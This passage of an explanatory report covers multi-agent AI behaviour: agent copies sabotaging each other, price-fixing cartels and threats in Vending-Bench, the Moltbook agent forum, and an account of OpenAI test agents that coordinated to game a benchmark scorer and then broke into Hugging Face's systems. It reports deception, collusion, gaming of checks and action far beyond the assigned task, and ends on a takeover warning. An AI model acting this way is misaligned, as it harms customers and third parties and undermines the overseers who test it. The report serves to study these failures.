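Some truces also went against what the users would have wanted. In many of the successful episodes, the copies apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, they held a contest to see which language performed best. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the other two abandoned what their users had asked for.

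Anderson argues that as developers train agents to pursue their tasks more forcefully, increasingly subtle mistakes in how people set up those tasks could start conflicts, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate. In this experiment, the only mistake was that three people had asked for different things. Separate permissions or a note about the other copies might have prevented the conflict, but nobody checking one copy's instructions would have seen a need for either.

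### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a vending-machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them, manages its stock and sets prices. In the Arena version, several agents run rival machines at the same location and can email one another. By February 2026, Futurism had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in Arena.

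These cartels can be fragile. In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two not to sell below $2.15. Once they had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Arena customers nearly always buy the cheapest option, so a price one cent lower could win most of them.

Anthropic has traced some of the misconduct to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, this training inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misbehavior in the previous model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic left it out for Opus 4.8.

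Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company no longer found the deception or power-seeking it had seen in earlier models. But Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price. Anderson therefore overstates the change in writing that the lying, cartels, threats and refusals to pay refunds then disappeared.

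Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. In the single-agent version, it finished with $2,992 at the highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It paid about thirty times as much to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. Removing the training probably does not explain the whole drop. At a lower reasoning setting the gap was much smaller, $5,787 compared with $7,971, and Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning made Opus 4.8 lose track of earlier events. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test of the training.

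The next release lost much of this improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 again negotiated deceptively and tried to control competitors. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten with so few runs.

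Five Arena runs that put Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 against GPT-5.5 show how much an agent's behavior depends on the other agents present. Only Fable 5 ever proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 never did. If no other agent had proposed it, Opus 4.8 would have appeared less willing to collude than it was. Fable 5 finished behind both rivals despite colluding.

Claude Opus 5, a later model, was also an unreliable partner. It broke 11 truces across its Arena runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Anderson points out that Arena is almost the only multi-agent test that developers include in their system cards.

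### Bargaining for real goods

Agents with opposed interests do not always form cartels or sabotage each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), run in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, whereas markets such as Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace are simulated. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, and the agents then negotiated without further human input. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

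Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, the same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

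People did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which is not far from an even split. A person who sees only one sale cannot know what another agent would have got for the item. The disadvantage became visible only when Anthropic compared the same items across several markets.

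The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. The agents' good behavior may therefore be weak evidence of how they would act for companies that stand to lose money.

### How much the instructions explain

A simple explanation for the cartels is that the agents were following their instructions, which in Vending-Bench are to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. When sellers compete repeatedly, keeping prices high can maximise long-run profit, as the Bertrand arithmetic shows. Fish and colleagues also changed prices substantially by rewording a few lines of the prompt.

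The agents often recognised that they were in a simulation, which may be why they broke rules. This makes it harder to predict what they would do in a real business. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude, apparently to avoid a penalty in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. A model that refuses because of possible penalties might still collude where regulators are not watching. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

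But instructions cannot be the whole explanation. Lee gave four models the same prompt, and the share of extra profit they captured ranged from none to 79%. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel in the Arena runs where Opus 4.8 joined them. In Project Deal, the choice of model affected prices, but telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices those sellers had asked for. In the contested-server experiment, the copies' instructions were to rewrite a program and did not mention profit or rivals.

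An instruction to make money gives agents a reason to collude, but whether they do depends heavily on their training and on the other agents they meet. A rule against collusion in the prompt may not stop them. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of agents set production quantities instead of prices. A ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but external enforcement did.

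## Moltbook: AI agents on an open social network

On Moltbook, a publicly readable internet forum for AI agents, thousands of strangers chose the models and wrote their instructions. Researchers had done both in the experiments on pricing and contested servers, and could run those experiments again. In early 2026, Moltbook's agents appeared to found a religion and declare humanity obsolete. People were behind at least some of these posts, but researchers still disagree about how many, because public posts don't reliably show who decided to write them.

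### How the site works and how it grew

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. The site resembles Reddit. Agents post in topical forums called submolts and comment and vote on one another's posts, while people may only read. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to the files and messaging apps on a person's computer. Fortune (2026) reported that owners create an OpenClaw agent and then direct it to join the site.

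Much of what distinguishes an agent from others is stored in text files that its owner can edit. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophical study of these agents, describes the main ones. SOUL.md sets out the agent's character, MEMORY.md holds a compressed history, and HEARTBEAT.md wakes the agent on a schedule. At each wake-up the agent loads its files, reads the feed, decides whether to post, comment or vote, and then stops until the next one. Moltbook's instructions asked for at least four hours between visits, although Schlicht has said the usual interval is about 30 minutes. An owner can also message the agent at any time and tell it what to post.

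The number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many took part. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the site listed about 1.6 million agents on 2 February, but only 20,894, or 1.3%, had ever posted. Signing up creates an agent automatically, and many owners never set theirs up. The security company Wiz found an unprotected Moltbook database, which showed that about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. By June the site claimed nearly 2.9 million agents and described about 207,000 as human-verified.

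Activity peaked in the second week. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, counts tens of thousands of agents that were active for less than two weeks and only hundreds that were active for three months or more. Meta bought Moltbook in March and moved the site's team into Meta's AI division. The site stayed open, and by 15 June its agents had written 3.0 million posts and 10.4 million comments (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, 2026).

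### What the agents wrote about

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 122,438 posts from roughly Moltbook's first week and sorted their titles into six themes: agent identity and consciousness, tools and infrastructure, markets, community coordination, security, and helping humans. Identity and consciousness drew a notable share of the discussion, but the tone was mostly neutral, and positive emotion appeared mainly in greetings and welcomes. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found toxic language concentrated in political and economic topics in a separate set of about 44,000 early posts.

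Posts containing instructions meant to manipulate other agents are a more practical worry, because an OpenClaw agent that reads one may have access to its owner's files. Simula Research Laboratory found such instructions in 2.6% of the content it examined. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people bypassed the site's checks to run manipulation campaigns and post large volumes of spam.

Agents also gave away information without being attacked. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents they studied had posted sensitive details about their owners that were not in the agents' public profiles. These details ranged from occupations to health and finances.

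### Human patterns and missing conversations

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found several statistical patterns known from human forums in over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. Activity and popularity were heavy-tailed, meaning a few agents and posts accounted for a very large share of the total, and attention to a post faded over time much as it does among people. One difference from human forums was that upvotes rose less than in proportion to the size of a discussion.

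A heavy tail on Moltbook can have the same shape as one on a human forum without being produced by popularity or habit. In the first ten days, four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments collected, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a script. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that a single author made 6,384 posts in 15 days, about 426 a day, although Moltbook nominally allowed one every half hour, or 48 a day.

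The clearest differences are in conversation. Using data up to 5 February, Ning Li of Tsinghua University drew a link from each commenter to the agent that wrote the post. Only 742 of the 68,207 links had a matching link in the other direction, a reciprocity of 1.09%, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. About 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, so most threads had no nested replies.

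People or agents on a ten-day-old network have had little time to return comments, which may explain part of the gap. But *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, which used months of data, still found less reciprocity than on Reddit. It also found that agents commented in a narrower range of communities than Reddit users with similar activity.

The low reciprocity may depend more on the feed and the memory files than on the models. An agent wakes, reads the posts in its feed and stops, and its memory file does not normally hold a full record of what it has read. In Li's data, 86% of first contacts between two agents began with a new post that had fewer than ten upvotes. A designer could change the feed and the memory files without retraining any model.

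### Drift over weeks and months

Early studies suggested that agents changed as they used the site. According to *The Moltbook Files*, agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data, and increasingly wrote the kinds of posts that earned upvotes.

Lai and colleagues followed the site for longer. They converted each post or comment into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each agent and week, they measured the average distance between the agent's own texts, and the distance from those texts to the nearest ones by other agents. Among 30,076 agents that posted regularly, texts became less varied within each agent, slightly more similar between agents, and slightly less similar to a sample of human writing on Reddit.

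Some agents' output stayed varied. In interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, Lai and colleagues found that the owners of these agents tended to value novelty, supply unusual material and change that material when the output became repetitive. Stepping in more often did not by itself distinguish them from other owners.

The agents may have made one another more alike, as in the naming game, but nobody ran the same agents for the same months with the feed switched off. An agent working alone might also become repetitive as its memory file fills with its own earlier posts.

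Moltbook's communities, called submolts, have distinct writing styles. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), based on 100 days of data and 179,062 agents, attributes these differences to agents gathering where others already write as they do, rather than picking up the local style. Both processes would produce the same differences on any one day, so telling them apart requires records of the same agents over time.

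### Were the viral stories real?

Within days of the launch, people were sharing screenshots of agents claiming consciousness, announcing a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and discussing secret languages. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

Humans certainly produced some of the material. The database flaw that Wiz discovered let anyone post under any agent's name, and a person used it to write one dramatic post, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. The Wired journalist Reece Rogers gained access to the site by copying the commands an agent would send.

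These cases prove that people could pose as agents but not how often they did. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure this from 91,792 posts. An agent left alone wakes on a timer, Li reasoned, so its posts should be evenly spaced, while an owner may prompt it at any hour. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

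If one agent's gaps between posts are 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours, the standard deviation is zero, so the CoV is 0. If another agent's gaps are 0.2, 7, 1 and 11 hours, the average is 4.8 hours and the standard deviation is 4.44 hours, so the CoV is about 0.93. The two agents post about equally often, but their CoVs are very different.

Li counted a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced, so the second agent is ambiguous, although it looks erratic. Its label also depends on the formula for the standard deviation, which Li does not specify. Dividing the sum of squared differences by the number of gaps minus one, as statisticians often do for samples, would raise the agent's CoV to 1.07 and change its label to human-influenced.

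A revised version of *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) extended the data from ten days to fourteen and required five posts per agent instead of three:

| CoV | Li's interpretation | First version, 7,807 agents | Revised version, 9,838 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Ambiguous | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six viral themes and looked up its author. In the first version, the earliest posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion came from authors with a CoV above 1. The first anti-human post came from an author with an ambiguous CoV of 0.88, and the other two authors had posted too little to classify. Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

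Four classifiable authors are weak evidence for that conclusion. Four authors picked at random from those Li classified would include three or more with a CoV above 1 about 14% of the time, and no clearly autonomous author about 29% of the time. The first author to use a keyword may also have had no influence on a theme's later popularity, especially since the keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness".

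### Errors in reading the clock

An agent can post irregularly without any help from its owner, because it decides at each wake-up whether to post. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability q each time, independently of what it did before. The CoV of its gaps is then

√(1 − q).

An agent that posts at half its wake-ups has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth has 0.95. An agent's CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. So Li's method would label most selective agents ambiguous even with no human involvement.

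An interruption can push an agent's CoV above 1. In response to the Wiz discovery, Moltbook went offline for what Li describes as 44 hours, although the start and end times given in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. An agent with nine gaps of exactly 4 hours and one of 44 has an average gap of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 12, so its CoV is 1.5 even though its timing is almost perfectly regular. With 39 four-hour gaps instead of nine, the CoV would still be 1.25. Li does not mention removing the shutdown from the gaps when describing the method. If it stayed in, many agents active before and after it could be mislabeled.

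The opposite error is also possible, because a person can write every word and have a script publish it on a timer. The first version required only three posts, which leave two gaps that may be similar by chance. If posts arrive at random, two gaps give a CoV below 0.5 between 35% and 50% of the time, depending on which standard deviation is used. The revision's stricter minimum reduced this problem but left 82% of authors with too few posts to classify.

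Li mainly checked the method against the shutdown, after which everyone had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. Li took this as a sign that human-operated accounts came back first. But the revised paper also attributes a burst of regular posting from 3 to 6 February to autonomous agents resuming before people did. These explanations conflict, and agents that ran on a timer also needed their owners to reconnect them.

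Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.14% in the paper's first version and to 0.06% in the revision, where Li therefore counts it as human-driven. However, the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in Moltbook's instructions, also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%. Evidently, content that people did not prompt could also become less common after the shutdown.

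Other support weakened as the data grew. In the first version, authors who posted at irregular times were somewhat more likely to post promotional content and to have owners with no Twitter followers. In the revision, posting times were no longer meaningfully related to either.

Lewis objects that irregular timing does not prove human authorship. She presents three agents from the first twelve days and argues that their sub-second timestamps and other machine signatures rule out a person operating them. These agents wrote about their own memory files and the limits of their software, so at least some introspective posts probably came from agents. Because the three cases were hand-picked, they cannot show how common this was.

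Li was right to warn against treating the viral stories as evidence of what agents do when left alone. The database flaw and Stewart's tracing support that warning better than the posting times, which do not show that the stories were overwhelmingly driven by humans.

### Influence without a prompt

Many posts are probably shaped by both the agent and its owner, though people in the dispute treat each post as the work of one or the other. An owner who writes "you are fascinated by consciousness" in SOUL.md and then leaves the agent alone will get regular posts about consciousness. *When Agents Talk* compares such an agent to a programmable persona.

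Owners also shape their agents in less deliberate ways. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents to their owners' Twitter accounts and compared 43 features of their writing, including topics, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This held even for agents whose owners had written no public description for them, and pairs that were similar in one respect tended to be similar in others. Luo and colleagues think agents pick up these traits in everyday work, as they read their owners' messages and documents. Some of the similarity could also come from a private SOUL.md file, which an owner may have filled in even if the public description is blank.

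Anthropic expected copies in ordinary use to be less uniform than its experimental groups. Moltbook partly supports this because owners bring variety to their agents, though Lai and colleagues found that this variety shrank over time.

### Smaller groups under closer watch

Researchers can trace causes more easily when they know who sent each message. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave a small group of OpenClaw agents email accounts, file storage and a shared chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using and attacking the agents. Many of the failures needed only one agent and one person, such as when an agent obeyed someone who was not its owner.

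Others arose between agents. Two agents kept answering each other in a loop that consumed computing resources. In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow rules in an outside document that the researcher could edit, and the agent then shared a link to the document with a second agent. Contact could also help. One agent warned another about a suspicious request, and the two agreed to be more careful.

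The AI Village, a public project run by the nonprofit Sage since 2025, gives a handful of agents from different developers their own computers, a group chat and a common goal, such as raising money for charity. Viewers can follow what each agent does. While organising an event, the agents spent time on a contact list that did not exist. This kind of error cascade is hard to confirm on Moltbook, where outsiders cannot check what an agent had in its files.

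Both projects show more clearly how a failure developed, but they are collections of cases with few agents and no repeated runs. They cannot show how often a loop or an invented list would occur, or whether it would spread among thousands of agents.

### What an open site adds

Moltbook's agents run on different models, have owners with different aims, and face spammers and attackers who are not part of any experiment. Laboratories usually keep these conditions apart. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as the largest persistent agent-only society open to the public. An open site can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as four accounts flooding the comments or agents casually disclosing their owners' health conditions. It also runs for months, long enough for slow drift to appear.

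The same openness makes causes hard to establish. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that the agents' configuration files stay on their owners' machines and cannot be accessed from Moltbook. An outside researcher who sees two agents make the same claim cannot tell whether one copied the other, both run on the same model, both belong to the same person, or both read the same instructions from the site. Owners may also swap models or rewrite files without notice. Researchers cannot restart the site with one thing changed, as they can in closed simulations such as Emergence World.

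Moltbook's operator could answer some of these questions by hiding certain posts from a random selection of agents and comparing what those agents write next with what the others write. Random selection would spread differences in owners, models and private files evenly between the two groups, so a lasting difference in their posts would be good evidence that agents were influencing one another.

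## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

OpenAI gave its agents a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators' records included the written reasoning of more than a thousand agents and the messages those agents sent. These records were much better than what outsiders had for Moltbook, where they could rarely tell who had decided to write a post.

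Most of the detail comes from two 26 August reports, one by OpenAI and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research wrote METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### From a request for help to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to work for days. It switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

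Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not lead to the flag. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks noticed traces of other agents on a service that the test environments shared, and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

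Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by simply submitting the flags. Instead, they put much of their effort over the next few days into trying to deceive the scorer.

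The mistake lasted partly because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it normally could not tell the others whether it had passed. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the ready-made flags, in case the scorer disqualified them for it. This resembles an error cascade, although many agents could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the paper on their own.

On 10 July, some agents began trying to get into Hugging Face's systems to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. Early the next morning, one agent found an attack that succeeded, a second reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. The agents gained administrator-level access to some of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

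At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

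Stealing the test's answers was only part of the agents' motive, though early coverage, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), described the attack as an attempt to do that. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of past attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

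### Coordinators, conventions and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. The second agent, called PHASEONE[big] in METR's report, sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

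OpenAI had given PHASEONE[big] no authority over the others. Agents followed it because its requests matched their existing goals, or because they treated an assignment as a kind of instruction. Other coordinators emerged once the attack on Hugging Face began and sorted agents into separate "lanes" of work.

The agents also developed rules for shared work, using words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. One agent needed to replace a file belonging to a teammate that had gone silent. It looked up what the group had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The teammate later returned and thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, then took the silence as consent.

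Some conventions spread from agent to agent, as in the naming game, but these had a practical use. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a different agent, apparently independently, had the same idea because the main list of messages had grown too long. This time others copied it, and mailboxes had received about 19,500 entries by the end of 13 July. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent them.

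Most of the agents were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand each other. They often understood messages that seem too short to make sense without more context, including the first request for help. METR suggests that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already shared much of the necessary context.

METR believes that the group of agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. But the agents had found no general way past the scorer by 13 July, and the investigators could not determine how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them.

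### Agents that risked their own runs

The group differed most clearly from a lone agent in experiments that could end the run of the agent performing them. For example, agents wanted to know what would happen if a test environment crashed, or what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer. A lone agent has nothing to gain from such an experiment because it may no longer be running when the result arrives, but in a group, other agents can use the result.

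PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer said it would try something that might crash its environment, then report back. It never reported back, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Another agent promised to take part in a different experiment, then tried to delay for two hours. A fellow agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that its run had little value left and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but added, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". Its reasoning suggests it went ahead, though METR did not confirm this.

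These agents may have been less selfless than they appear. Many volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen a flag they should not have seen, so they believed they were giving up very little. Agents with more to lose could be more careful. The agent that first proposed experimenting on the scorer removed its own version of the experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score greater than the benefit.

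METR did not notice agents using others' findings while holding back their own effort. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had behaved much less cooperatively, but they were competing for a limited number of places. One agent's success on ExploitGym took nothing away from another's, so an agent usually lost little by sharing a discovery.

### "Peers doing it"

The instructions for each task allowed agents to use only the specified flaw. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and METR found none that concluded it was allowed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

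Some agents treated the board as a source of permission. One noted that nobody had posted a HOLD against using some access it had obtained, and concluded that it was free to explore further. Seeking the group's approval could also restrain an agent. An agent that was thinking of emailing a real person to ask for access to a private dataset first asked the others for consent. The agent whose discoveries had opened the way into Hugging Face vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea.

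One agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. Others cut back what they did, but ethical doubts seldom made a material difference. In a search of about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought it was not their job, while others saw no obvious way to alert one and did not look for a way. A few raised their concerns on the board instead.

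### Impossible tasks, long runs and learned collaboration

The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this set. Allowing for the size of each set, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

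The benchmark's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at roughly 30% to 40%. Both figures could be right if models answered some of the impossible tasks by cheating.

Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking that OpenAI allowed an agent. This may be because an agent that works longer has more chances to leave the permitted route, even if more thinking doesn't make it less honest. If the chance is 1% at each stage of its work, the chance that it has left at least once is about 10% after 10 stages and 63% after 100. A short test of the same model would therefore usually miss the behavior. The real increase may be steeper, because OpenAI found that agents often turned to more forbidden methods the longer they worked.

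A third explanation is that the models learned to work together during training. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to other copies and exchange information with them through an official tool. In some training runs without this tool, agents began leaving notes where other agents might find them. On 12 May, for example, an agent that could not reach a protein database file left a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and started writing their own, and training then reinforced the habit.

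OpenAI believes this habit began when agents generalised from the official tool, where working together is beneficial. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unsanctioned communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Other forms of cheating also became more common. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company does not report a comparison with a similar model trained without the tool, which would test the explanation more directly.

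### Did the group change its members?

The agents on the board may have been the ones most inclined to cheat, or the board may have led them to do things they would not have done otherwise. Selection clearly played a part. OpenAI was running at least 20,000 agents, and the 1,200 that used the board (at most 6%) had usually found it while looking for a way round an impossible task. Agents also came up with the idea of a board independently. The agent that started the main board on 8 July did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier.

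METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began on 11 July. Over 90% of them quickly joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Participation had been about 20% before an agent showed that the attack worked. Something the agents read most likely caused the jump. Selection is a poor explanation because most of these agents were already present, with the same weights and the same tasks.

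But the board could have influenced the agents who read it in two ways. It gave them a working method, which some might have used even if they had found it alone. It also showed them that others were using the method, which could have led them to conform. Among the 100 agents whose motives the AI model classified, 97 were interested in the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Taken at face value, this suggests that having the method mattered more than knowing that others used it. However, agents may not write down everything that influences them, and Vaid's experiments had shown that a single accepted cheat in a shared record can greatly increase cheating.

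METR's records cannot separate the two influences because they cover only agents that used the board. An experiment could separate them by giving copies the same impossible tasks under three conditions. Some copies would have no board, some would find the method on a board with no sign of other agents, and some would see other agents using the method. The difference between the last two groups would measure the effect of peers. OpenAI has cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers, so the experiment would probably need a different model.

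The best explanation so far is that a tendency to cheat brought agents to the board, and the board then changed what many of them did. It gave them skills and targets they would probably not have found alone. In a few documented cases, such as the vetoed email, a message from a peer also changed an agent's decision about what was acceptable, but nobody knows how common that was.

### An outlier or a warning

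OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The scale was unusual, but agents had behaved similarly before. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, heavy traffic from agents brought down the shared service. OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents had set up a new board by the following afternoon.

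OODA Loop's *What Happened* argues that the earlier cases cannot be excused as part of a hacking test, because models still in training had already built a board for sharing ways to hack and cheat. The note about the protein file supports this, since the task had nothing to do with security. The UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across test runs during the institute's own cyber testing.

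OpenAI's stronger argument is that customers use its models with more protection. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and standing instructions used in production. In one passage of its report, OpenAI links this result to ChatGPT. In another, it links the result to Codex, its coding product, and describes the experiments as preliminary.

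A hundredfold drop is large for one agent, but its value for a group depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI does not give. Suppose that 20,000 agents each have the same independent chance of finding a way into another company's systems, and that one success is enough because the agents share what they find. The group's chance of getting in then grows with its size, just as the chance of a rare failure grows with the number of runs:

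| Chance for one agent, before and after a hundredfold cut | Chance for a group of 20,000, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, cut to 1 in 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000, cut to 1 in 1,000,000 | 86% | 2% |

The same safeguard could therefore remove nearly all of the risk or leave most of it in place. Safeguards that also stopped agents from sharing or reusing a method would reduce the risk by more than this calculation shows.

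Speaking for herself, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion and called the incident a major warning shot. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, which she imagined beginning inside an AI company. She also thought agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden, lasting foothold in such a company within another six months.

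This view has some support, because the group kept going when individual agents stopped. The founder of the main board handed its work to a successor, and later agents learned from experiments that had ended other agents' runs. But the agents had the narrow aim of passing a test, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. "Halfway" is also an impression, and it depends on assumptions about how quickly agents would take up larger aims. The incident is better evidence that agents can organise a serious attack without human direction than that they want lasting control.

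### Limits of the investigation

Soon after the attack, Clement Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI told Fortune that it would publish a technical report (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026), and published it a month later. Forlini points out that the report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

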